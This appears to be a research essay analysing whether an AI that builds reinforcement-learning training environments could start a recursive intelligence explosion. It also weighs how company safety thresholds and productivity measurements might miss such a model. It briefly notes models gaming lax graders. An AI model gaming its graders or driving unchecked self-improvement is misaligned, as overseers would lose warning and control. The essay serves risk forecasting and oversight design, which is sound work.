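Inventing environments is hard, which is a good reason to doubt that a model could excel at it and still rate below 2x. Building a new kind of environment is mostly engineering, which is also much of what an AI company's employees do. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that human engineers take a few days to make a good new class of environments. An AI would therefore have to succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours,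 which he expected in maybe three years. By his rough conversion, an AI that matches people on two-day tasks is already a 10x AI. He was very unsure of all these numbers, but a model that could reliably do several days of engineering would surely be useful for more than building environments.

The doubt is weaker for a model that only fills existing settings with well-chosen tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought choosing tasks well depends more on knowing the field and having long experience of what models find difficult than on skill in machine learning. One said a very heavy user of a coding assistant might judge this better than an AI researcher. DeepSeek's results also suggest that a model can be much better at writing tasks than at doing them. So the model in the counterexample is more likely to write many good tasks for familiar settings than to invent new settings.

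## Whether making training environments could start an intelligence explosion

A low rating does no harm unless the model's environments also set off rapid progress. One large batch of good environments would give the company one better model. For progress to feed on itself, the company needs a loop:

1. A model makes training environments.
2. The company trains the next model in them.
3. The next model is better at making environments.
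4. Its environments teach its successor at least as much as it learned itself.

Making the environments requires graders that are hard to fool and tasks of the right difficulty, which models can already supply in some settings. Training requires computing power. For the loop to continue, the new model must also get better at writing tests, spotting cheating and judging what another model will find hard. A model that practises filing expense reports gets better at that, but not necessarily at these skills. The small models that Wang and colleagues trained never took over GPT-5's job of making the environments. DeepSeek came closer, because one of its own models helped to make the tasks, but that was only one round of the loop. Each generation also needs harder tasks than the last to keep learning at the same rate.

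*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes loops like this with three quantities. The gain is how much a better AI raises the productivity of later research. The hardness is how quickly improvements become more difficult to find. The delay is the time before an improvement leads to better research. If making the environments, training the model and putting it to work takes six months, the loop completes two cycles a year, however large the gain is. The loop can continue with people involved if they check and use the AI's work efficiently, so the 50 employees directing the environment-making model in the earlier example wouldn't necessarily stop it.

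### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson (2025) use a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to show what decides whether such a loop speeds up. In the model, AIs do all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and each writes one paper a month. There is one AI at first, and its first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AIs.

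If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the number of papers needed rises by half each time, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Progress speeds up if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, because the number of AIs writing them doubles.

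Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson express this with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if r is above 1, get slower if it is below 1, and take the same time if it is exactly 1.

For example, suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, they take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even then, software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year, so a loop that is slowing down can still cause a lot of trouble.

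### One jump or continuing acceleration

The environment-making model in the earlier example raised output from 5,000 environments a year to 500,000, a single hundredfold jump. Suppose a model's ability rises by one step whenever the number of good environments grows tenfold. The jump then raises ability by two steps. If each step lets the model make three times as many good environments, the next round adds about one more step, the round after that about half a step, and so on, for a total of fewer than four steps. Progress would keep speeding up only if each step raised output more than tenfold. How much each step raises output is therefore the most important number, and nobody has published a measurement of it for environments.

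Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also separate the initial jump in speed from any later acceleration. For the scenario in Forethought's interviews, where 30 fast copies replace each employee, their median guess is that software progress immediately becomes 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. For r, which determines what happens next, their median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They think progress will probably (about 60 per cent) speed up further after the jump, at least for a while.

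At those medians, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last in Davidson and Houlden's version of the formula, which allows for AIs duplicating one another's work and for a fixed supply of chips for experiments. Most of the acceleration comes from the jump, which cuts the doubling time from three months to about 11 days. Davidson and Houlden also expect r to fall as software approaches its limits. Overall, they put the probability of more than three years of AI progress in one year at about 60 per cent, and of more than ten years at about 20 per cent.

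The estimate of 1.2 starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8 because greater efficiency also lets a company train a more capable model. Improvements made after the initial training raise it to 4. The lack of growth in computing power for experiments lowers it to 3, and the lack of ever-larger machines on which to make easy discoveries lowers it to 1.7. They also expect returns to worsen by 2030, which lowers it to 1.2.

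Small changes to this chain can determine whether there is an explosion. The doubling near the start is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If the experiments are right and everything else stays the same, r is about 1, the border between an explosion and no explosion. Davidson and Houlden say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

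The estimate also doesn't apply directly to training environments. Davidson and Houlden don't model how AIs improve software, and they cite the difference between generating data and designing algorithms as an example of what they omit. They also assume that AIs do all the research. If a model makes environments while people do everything else, improving the model speeds up only part of the work, so an r slightly above 1 would no longer be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

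### Why a narrow model might be enough

Greenblatt doubts that better training environments will cause a sudden acceleration, but in the Redwood Research post on scaling up reinforcement learning, he writes that AIs generating their own environments could cause faster-than-exponential progress, much as AIs automating the rest of AI research could. He doesn't expect this to show up much in overall progress, and he would expect any effect to build gradually. A reader asked under the post why this didn't play a bigger part in his estimate, since it seemed a plausible way for self-improvement to start.

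AI 2027 gives environments a large role at a later stage, in the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland put a 15 per cent chance on there being little difference between the two, 30 per cent on a scientific obstacle (such as a training method that needs too much data), and 55 per cent on the coder's training environments not having taught it the missing skills. In a little under half of that 55 per cent, new environments would need no more computing power than the old ones. In the rest they would need much more, because a model might have to practise running a team of AIs on a research project that lasts for years of the AIs' own working time.

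If those guesses are about right, a model that could make the right environments would probably supply the main thing needed for the next stage. But in AI 2027 that model is the superhuman coder, which the labour multiple would not miss. The 55 per cent supports the claim that environments matter, but it is little evidence that a model with a low rating could make them. Kokotajlo and Lifland hope that the methods that worked for coding will work for research with some tinkering, since coding also has qualities that are hard to grade, such as whether the code is clean, secure and faithful to what a scientist wanted. If those methods don't work, somebody will have to invent a new one, and some of the 55 per cent could move into the scientific category.

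A narrow model fits more naturally into an older account, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that AI development could speed itself up without any general-purpose agent. Drexler divides AI research into loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and searching for better network designs. None of these requires competence at everything, so a company could have a specialised AI service for each. The collection of services would then improve as a whole, without any single AI having to rewrite itself. In 2019 he already listed developing training sets among the services that AI provided to AI developers.

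This picture also shows how rating tools one at a time could mislead. Suppose ten narrow tools each do a different tenth of a company's research work instantly. Any one of them makes the staff 1.11 times as fast, so an evaluator who rated them separately would never see a higher multiple. Yet nine of them together make the staff ten times as fast, and all ten leave the staff with no research work to do.

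Drexler gives less support to the idea that one narrow tool could start an intelligence explosion alone. The feedback loop he describes speeds up as AI takes over more research tasks. He also expected "the definition and construction of tasks" to depend on human insight for some time, and making training environments is close to that kind of work.

### Whether better environments are already in the trend

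Greenblatt wrote his post in September 2025 to answer people who said that companies had been training on very poor environments, and that AI ability would jump once companies had good ones. He replied that companies had been improving their environments all along, and that this probably explained a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. The steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which seems very important to the people working on it. Without the next improvement in environments, progress would have slowed.

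He adds that a company putting much more effort into environments would probably take that effort from something almost as useful. He counts only about two advances in 20 years that massively broke the trend. One was deep learning at substantial scale, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and the other may have been the large-scale training of text predictors that began with GPT-1.

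This is a good argument against expecting a leap from a slightly better batch of environments, but it is weaker against the environment-making model. The old trend depended on companies hiring more people and spending more money each year. A model that makes a hundred times as many good environments is an unusually large advance, and the company can use it without taking staff away from other work. Greenblatt's own count implies about one massive break a decade, which would mean about a one-in-four chance of at least one in any three years, although better environments are only one of many possible causes.

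Greenblatt also doubts that models will suddenly become able to build their own environments at some critical threshold. Models can help people build mediocre environments long before they can build high-quality ones mostly alone, so the benefit should arrive gradually. This seems right, and it would give a company some warning if the benefit were being measured. But a loop with an r above 1 also starts gradually, so a slow start is poor evidence that the loop's growth will stay slow.

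He also expects progress in making training data to carry over less well than other algorithmic progress to models several years later. This point gets less attention but may weaken the loop more. A company that discovers a more efficient way to train keeps the benefit, whereas a company with a million environments may have models that pass nearly all of them in two years. It would still have its method for making environments, but it would have to make new, harder ones.

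### What a billion dollars buys

Greenblatt's cost estimates suggest that a big AI company could afford a great many training environments. In 2025 he thought such a company might reasonably spend a twentieth of its budget on them, or about a billion dollars. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. A hundred dollars pays for about an hour of a decent software engineer's time. He estimated that training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, for 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each.

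These figures make the hundredfold jump look less likely, because the company also has to pay for training. Suppose an environment costs $1,000 to make and another $1,000 to train on. A budget of $2 billion then covers a million environments. If a model makes the environments for free, the same budget covers two million. If training on each costs only $10, free environments raise the number from about 2 million to 200 million. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on the training cost, which Greenblatt could only estimate to within a factor of 100. Mechanize's figure of about $2,400 per task is above his whole range and would make the jump even smaller.

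The cost of computing power for training also limits how often the company can repeat the jump. Training on 500,000 environments at $1,000 each costs $500 million, which the largest companies can afford. A second hundredfold increase would cost $50 billion. After the first jump, most of the improvement would have to come from environments from which the model learns more per attempt.

A company may also be unable to buy a million good environments this year at any reasonable price, because quality is hard to maintain as the number of tasks grows. Greenblatt expects the expansion to take a while if it depends on lots of human labour. A model that could produce good environments quickly would remove that delay, which might be worth more to the company than the money saved.

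### Whether a model can teach what it doesn't know

Building a grader requires knowing what a good answer looks like. An engineer can write a test for a sorting program in minutes, but a test for a good legal strategy requires a lawyer, and even the lawyer may not know whether a strategy is good until the case is over. If each field needs its own expertise, a model can't learn to make environments once and then apply the skill everywhere.

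One reply is that setting a problem takes less knowledge than solving it, as DeepSeek's tasks suggest. A student working through a textbook notices questions she can't yet answer, some of which would make good exercises. A model could do the same, train on the exercises, understand more, and then notice harder questions. But the method still requires some way to recognise the right answer, which is easy in arithmetic and hard in law. It may also use a lot of computing power, since the company has to train the model in every new subject.

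Reed (2026) takes the objection much further in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that an AI company could automate all of AI research and still not get an AI that is superhuman at everything, though he warns readers that he advances bombastic claims, "often flippantly". The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks that AIs improving themselves inside a data centre would keep getting better at their tests without getting much better at what the tests are meant to measure.

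He first argues that models become good at what they get to practise, and that for most jobs the companies have nothing suitable for them to practise on. The internet is full of writing about running a company or fighting a war, but it contains few records of the steps involved. He says Claude, for instance, can write good-sounding advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Training methods that get more out of each example don't help if there are no examples.

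Reed argues that simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because the AI can't check the simulation against the world. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the bug fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. When a plan depends on how customers, voters or enemies react, the information needed to judge it doesn't exist until somebody tries it. He concludes that companies will have to deploy their models throughout the economy, field by field, which takes years.

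Some of this is persuasive. Coding has better graders than almost any other subject, so if its graders make that many mistakes, graders for business or politics are likely to be worse. His description of how companies work now is also convincing. He cites an account by Mechanize in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure that somebody noticed in a leading model.

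But Reed makes an exception for coding, because the text of a program is the work itself, and he notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. This exception covers much of what the loop needs. An AI company has its own code, experiments and failed training runs, so a model could practise AI research on real problems with real results. Getting those results takes computing power and sometimes weeks, but the company doesn't have to start another business to get them. Reed's argument is therefore more convincing about where an explosion would stop than about whether it could start. A model that became superhuman at programming and AI research but stayed mediocre at running companies would still be a good reason for tighter security.

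He considers the reply that such a model could invent a way to learn on the job, leave the data centre and pick up everything else quickly. He doubts it, because the AIs would need a varied set of real problems to find out which way of learning works best. This is plausible, but people learn trades that neither evolution nor school prepared them for, and it's hard to say how much variety is enough.

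Reed's account of past progress even supports the opposing view. To show that algorithms haven't improved as much as people think, he cites two writers who attribute most of the gains per unit of computing power to better data. If they are right, a model that improved a company's training data would be automating the main source of progress.

### A forecast that may come true early

Greenblatt guessed that models would reach the 24-hour horizon at 80 per cent reliability around September 2028, three years after his post, and might then be able to build good new classes of environments. By METR's measurements, the best 80 per cent horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, just under three doublings short of 24 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, a model would get there around May 2027, more than a year ahead of his guess. Getting there in September 2028 would mean a slower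 pace of about one doubling every nine and a half months.

Time horizons at 50 per cent reliability support the same conclusion. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that Cotra thinks it is not unreasonable to expect 100 hours by the end of 2026. Greenblatt's 2025 extrapolation had models completing month-long tasks half the time after three years. A working month is about 170 hours, so if models reach 100 hours by the end of 2026, they will be less than one doubling short of a month, more than a year and a half before Greenblatt's extrapolation had them reaching it.

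More computing power and faster coding could also have caused the speed-up, so this doesn't show that better environments did. Still, anyone who relied on the three years should move the date earlier.

The 24-hour requirement is a guess and could be too high or too low. It could be too high if environments are easy to check, because a model can then fail often, as long as something reliably throws out the bad ones. If a model succeeds half the time and the check misses a fifth of the bad environments, the company keeps 50 good environments and 10 bad ones from 100 attempts, so a sixth of its collection is faulty. The requirement could be too low because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and Greenblatt expects models to do better on such tasks than in real work. A model that makes environments has to write the instructions and scoring itself.

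### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems alone could make it accelerate even if the number of researchers, the computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They identify the ways in which better algorithms lead to more discoveries, estimate the strength of each, and add up the strengths. Progress accelerates if the total is more than 1, meaning that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms speeds up discoveries by more than 1 per cent.

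Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent, because old ideas help people find new ones. It also makes the company's AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by another 1 per cent. The loop through the AI therefore has a strength of 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. Adding the direct effect gives 0.8, which is below 1, so progress fizzles out unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

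Suppose the AI also makes training environments, and this adds a loop with a strength of 0.25. The total rises to 1.05 and progress accelerates, although the new loop is far too weak to cause this alone. The environment-making model may therefore be more dangerous when combined with other kinds of automation than on its own. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find a similar effect in the wider economy, where research in different sectors and the money from higher output reinforce one another. In one of their simulations, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

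Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9 per cent more productive since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain per point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times at 15 per cent. On this evidence, AI progress is speeding up AI research, but not yet enough to be self-sustaining. They also find that this effect has been getting stronger, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

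They describe several ways an acceleration could end, including a shortage of good data. They also distinguish narrow from broad ability, and consider a future in which AIs get rapidly better at optimising algorithms while their effect on the rest of the economy lags. This is close to Reed's view, but they treat it as one possibility among several. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists wrote that the evidence for any of these limits wasn't overwhelming and that the calibration was "very loose".

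The 9 per cent estimate could be too high, since it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports have tended to be inflated. It also has the same weakness as the labour multiple. If a new model greatly improved a company's training environments without speeding up its engineers, the feedback would become stronger but the estimate would hardly change.

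## Repairing the definition

The exchange about the environment-making model, under *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, ended with a suggested fix. An AI would reach the level if it had a labour multiple of 2 on work that people would otherwise or typically do, or if total AI progress ran more than 1.5 times as fast. The suggestion left open whether the faster progress had to be "due to AI usage" or could be "just for whatever reason".

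### Adding a condition on total progress

The labour condition and the progress condition aren't equivalent. With a labour multiple of 2 and a quarter of the added speed lost to the compute bottleneck, software progress runs 1.75 times as fast. If software accounts for two fifths of progress, total progress runs at 1.3 times its old rate (0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6). For total progress to run at 1.5 times its old rate, software progress would have to run 2.25 times as fast, which takes a labour multiple of about 2.7. Greenblatt's 2026 formula gives 2.8, and his square-root rule gives about 5.

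An ordinary coding assistant will therefore meet the labour condition first. The progress condition matters only for an AI that speeds up progress without doing much of the staff's usual work.

The rule can still treat two tools with the same effect differently. If an environment-making model doubled the speed of software progress, total progress would run 1.4 times as fast and the model would meet neither condition. A coding assistant with the same effect would qualify, because its labour multiple would be about 2.3. Lowering the progress condition to 1.3 would let both qualify, but a speed-up that small is hard to detect. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* cites an Epoch AI estimate of the pace of efficiency gains in the first stage of training, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That threefold range is wider than the 2.25-fold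 software speed-up needed to meet the original progress condition of 1.5.

The progress condition also takes effect late. Suppose an environment-making model triples the speed of software progress, so that total progress runs 1.8 times as fast, and the company needs a year of results to be confident that the pace has changed. By then it has made as much progress as it would have made in almost 22 months at the old rate. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a level with the same drawback, because it applies only after a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially.

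The post about OpenAI makes a similar complaint about that company's highest level for self-improvement. One way to reach the level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. The post estimates that roughly three years' worth of progress would happen first. (OpenAI may change the level, since it is rewriting its safety rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

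### What may cause the speed-up

If any cause of faster progress counts, a company can meet the progress condition by buying chips. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives the example of a normal year when computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. Because growth compounds, 1.5 times that pace means 27-fold growth in a year.

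Suppose the company starts the year by doubling its chips on top of its usual growth, so computing power grows sixfold. If algorithms still improved threefold, effective compute would grow 18-fold, about 1.3 times the usual pace. But the extra chips also let the company run more experiments. By Greenblatt's 2026 formula, doubling the computing power for experiments makes software progress about 1.37 times as fast, so algorithms improve about 4.5-fold. Effective compute then grows 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the usual pace, so the company reaches the 1.5 line without any help from AI.

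A new training method can also be enough to speed up AI progress, as the arrival of reasoning models suggested. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of an acceleration driven by these models on three of four measures of AI capability.

Counting only progress "due to AI usage" excludes the chips but may not exclude the reasoning models. If the reasoning models' training depended on AI graders, AI usage helped cause the acceleration, and the grading model would qualify. Greenblatt had narrowed his definition to avoid this result, but the progress condition would bring it back.

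Anthropic is more careful about the cause of a speedup. One version of its threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has sustained without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation of research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling. A single good year caused by a new training method is less likely to meet all these conditions.

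The word "expect" matters most for the environment-making model, because it lets the company act before progress has sped up. But staff would have to foresee the environments' effects, and a low labour multiple gives them no reason to.

Counting research speed-ups from any cause still makes sense for a government, because they all leave it less time to prepare. It is much less useful for a company deciding which model files to secure.

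### Counting only research engineering

Greenblatt's own stricter alternative counts only AI's help with research engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment or finding out why a training run crashed. This work is easier to define and test than AI research as a whole, and it doesn't include grading millions of practice attempts.

Forecasters can use the same unit. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that AI systems will perhaps make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027.

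A company that switches to this definition shouldn't keep its old threshold. If engineering takes 60 per cent of staff time, doubling engineers' speed makes the staff as a whole only 1.4 times as fast by Amdahl's law, and total progress about 1.13 times as fast by Greenblatt's 2024 formula. A promise to act at 2x would therefore take effect much earlier than under the old definition.

Greenblatt expects the definition to become less meaningful in the longer term, and the same example suggests why. If AI makes the engineers 10 times as fast, the staff as a whole are 2.2 times as fast, and if it makes the engineers 1,000 times as fast, that figure rises only to 2.5. The rating has risen a hundredfold, but the company has gained very little. By then, it would be more useful for the company to know whether the AI can choose good experiments or come up with good ideas, neither of which affects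 the rating.

This definition also misses the environment-making model. If 600 of a company's 1,000 employees are engineers and 50 of those engineers build training environments, an AI that instantly did all the usual work of those 50 would make the engineers as a group 1.09 times as fast.

### Naming what the AI can do

A definition can avoid speedup multiples by naming an ability, such as full automation of AI research, which Greenblatt wishes he had included as a level. The company then doesn't have to choose a baseline year or imagine its staff working faster. The Redwood Research post argues that it should be relatively easy to judge whether AI can fully automate the research, at least for an AI company's employees. Someone there would notice if all the researchers could take two months off without slowing progress.

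Anthropic uses an ability of this kind as the other way to meet its threshold. Its models would have to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If 1,000 such employees cost $500,000 each per year, the AI could cost up to $2.5 billion a year.

Full automation may come too late to serve as a warning. Eth and Davidson think that if a software intelligence explosion happens, the first systems that can fully automate AI development could create far more advanced ones within months, even with no added computing power. A company that waited until then to improve its security would have very little time. The environment-making model would never qualify. One of its successors might, but only after the rapid progress that the company wanted to be warned about.

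Applying the definition to one team at a time might help. Google's framework has a level for a model that could do the whole job of "any team of researchers" trying to make the company's AI more capable, at about the same cost. If replacing one team is enough, a model that could do the work of a team of environment builders without human direction would qualify, however bad it was at everything else. If the model must be able to replace every such team, that one would not qualify. Google probably means the stricter version, since it recommends exceptional security at this level and warns that such a model could quickly lead to much more powerful capabilities.

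### Testing the environments directly

A company could also test for the dangerous ability itself. It would have the new model make a batch of training environments, then train a second model in them and check whether the second model got better at tasks it hadn't practised. Neither Anthropic's threshold nor Google's includes such a test.

Counting environments would be easier but nearly useless. *AutoEnv* (2025) describes an automated method that makes them for about $4.12 each, so a million dollars would buy more than 240,000. It is also hard to judge an environment's difficulty by looking at it. Models scored slightly higher on AutoEnv environments whose descriptions had reversed meanings than on the ordinary ones. A controlled experiment found that reversing the descriptions makes a task harder, so the method had probably made those environments simpler to begin with.

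*Environment Duels* (2026), a study of how language models create and solve environments, uses a suitable experimental design. Four authors each contributed 200 environments. The researchers trained a separate copy of the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set, then tested the copies on five benchmarks covering mathematics, tool use, programming and general reasoning. Because the copies started out identical and were trained the same way, differences between them should mostly reflect the environments. A company could add a set made by its own engineers for comparison.

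The researchers also measured how much hints helped the untrained model on each author's environments, to see whether this predicted how much the model would gain from training. A quick, reliable measure like this would let an evaluator screen new models without a training run each time.

The test also needs a control, since a model may improve simply because it gets more training. *RLVE* (2025) trained a small reasoning model in 400 hand-built environments and kept adjusting their difficulty to the model. This raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. The control, which continued the model's original training, raised the average by only 0.49 points despite using more than three times as much computing power.

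A company could easily miss a real gain. In *LegoEnv* (2026), training a Qwen model on 1,516 generated environments raised its pass rate from 37.6 per cent to between 38.3 and 41.3 per cent, depending on when the researchers measured it. The gains were not statistically significant. The model's training reward kept rising after its pass rate had levelled off, so the reward alone would have been misleading.

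When two models each pass about 40 per cent of tasks, a difference of two percentage points is statistically significant only with about 4,600 independent tasks per model, though fewer are enough if both attempt the same tasks. A company that used only a few hundred tasks might wrongly conclude that its model was harmless.

Even a large gain wouldn't show that progress could compound. The company would need to test that with a second round, using environments made by the newly trained model. The whole test might take months with a large model. A small model would be quicker to train, but it might learn to do the tasks without learning to make good new ones.

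### Four hypothetical systems

The table compares the definitions on four invented cases, with a threshold of 2x for both usual staff work and engineering.

- The fast junior coder makes the staff as a whole 2.2 times as fast, which makes total progress 1.4 times as fast.
- The environment-making model has a labour multiple of 1.05, but it triples the speed of software progress once the company trains on its environments.
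- The grader only scores attempts during training, and the training method that depends on it makes total progress 1.6 times as fast.
- The mediocre model hardly helps anybody, but its company doubles its chips on top of the usual growth.

| Definition | Fast junior coder | Environment-making model | Grader used only in training | Mediocre model, doubled chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x on usual staff work | Fires once staff have adapted to it; right | Doesn't fire; wrong | Doesn't fire; right | Doesn't fire; right |
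| Total progress above 1.5x because of AI | Doesn't fire; harmless if the labour condition also applies | Fires after progress speeds up; right but late | Fires after progress speeds up; probably wrong | Doesn't fire; right |
| Total progress above 1.5x for any reason | Doesn't fire; harmless if the labour condition also applies | Fires after progress speeds up; right but late | Fires after progress speeds up; probably wrong | On the line after a year; wrong about the model |
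| 2x on research engineering | Fires, probably a little earlier; right | Doesn't fire; wrong | Doesn't fire; right | Doesn't fire; right |
| Full automation of AI research | Doesn't fire; right | Fires only for a much better successor; too late | Doesn't fire; right | Doesn't fire; right |
| Environments that improve a successor | Doesn't fire if its environments are ordinary; right | Can fire before the company relies on it; right | Doesn't fire if the model must make whole environments; right | Doesn't fire if the control gets equal computing power; right |

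The grader is the most debatable case. One could fairly argue that an AI should count if the company would progress much more slowly without it, whatever job it does. But securing the grader would do little good if any competent model could replace it. The company would do better to take precautions with the models it trains using the grader.

For a company, combining the labour condition with the environment test is probably best, because together they can identify both the junior coder and the environment-making model before total progress reaches 1.5x. The company would have to pay for a training experiment with each major new model. It should probably also keep the progress condition for AI-caused speed-ups, because it can't design a test for a route nobody has thought of. The commenter who came up with the counterexample allowed for other routes by writing "or something else" after training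 environments.

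## Measuring the multiple

A company that promises to act when AI speeds up its research 2x has to find out whether that has happened. Nobody can observe how fast the same company would work without its AI, so every method relies on something easier to observe, such as the hours a programmer spends on a task or the number of experiments a team runs.

### Randomised trials

The most direct method is to randomize when people may use AI. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers of open-source software (programs whose code is public). The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average, so they must have believed it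 was reducing their time by about a fifth.

The first trial used AI tools from early 2025. In August, METR started a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18 per cent less time (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new developers 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). These results are multiples of 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include no effect.

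METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial lost developers who refused to work without AI and many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they were holding some tasks back. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. A participant's account of the first trial, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, describes a similar problem. He didn't submit important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

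Leaving out a few tasks can change the measured multiple a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. With AI, eight take 18 hours each and the other two take 2 hours each. If she submits only those eight to the trial, the measured multiple is 1.11. Over all ten, AI cuts the total from 200 hours to 148, a multiple of 1.35.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to allow for the missing developers and tasks and estimated a speed-up of about 20 per cent. Its writer deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high number and doesn't offer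 the result as a best guess.

METR is considering changes to the trial's design. It could assign everyone the same tasks, which would stop people from holding tasks back, but the trial would no longer measure the work they choose to do. It could also have each person work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but even fewer people might then agree to take part, and the trial would be worse at detecting small effects.

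An AI company could run a trial on its own engineers, but it would lose a lot of output when the result mattered. If AI had doubled the engineers' output, making half of them work without it would reduce their total output by a quarter for as long as the trial lasted.

### Staff surveys

Surveys are much cheaper, and they can cover work that is hard to time. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median multiples for the three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2.

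Respondents put the gain in value at about 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x for March 2027. The March 2025 figure is slightly above the 1.1x to 1.2x from a small survey in late 2024. METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the answers, though the trend may be real. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged themselves in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work it could inspect, and it was confident that both were exaggerating.

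The answers were also inconsistent. One question asked how long it would take to produce equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would need to hire. The second number should be higher because colleagues have to coordinate. METR did not find the difference it expected, which suggests that many people answer from a general impression.

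If respondents overestimated their time savings by 40 percentage points, as the developers in the first trial did, a reported 2x would correspond to a true multiple of only 1.11. Someone who reports 2x believes that AI saves half their time, and subtracting 40 points leaves a saving of a tenth. There is no particular reason to expect the same error with newer tools, though, and no later study has measured it directly.

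AI companies' own surveys have been smaller or less clear. According to METR, Anthropic asked fewer than 20 people each about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and about 130 in the Slack poll that gave a median of 4 for Mythos Preview. Greenblatt complains in the Redwood Research post about that poll that Anthropic published almost nothing about the question or how long people spent on it. He lists four things that "productivity uplift" could mean:

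- how much faster everyone would have to work without AI to be as useful, which is the labour multiple;
- how many times larger the staff would have to be without AI;
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI;
- how much of the work the AI did.

An employee could give a different number for each. A commenter under the post considers the last two "relatively useless" because they ignore how AI changes what people work on. An employee may also report her own speedup when the company wants to know about its overall progress. If everyone at an AI company worked three times as fast and produced twice as much value, Greenblatt's 2026 formula implies that total AI progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast. Someone asked "How much does AI speed things up?" could honestly give any of these three numbers.

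According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40 per cent of their team's headcount and 30 per cent of their team's computing power.

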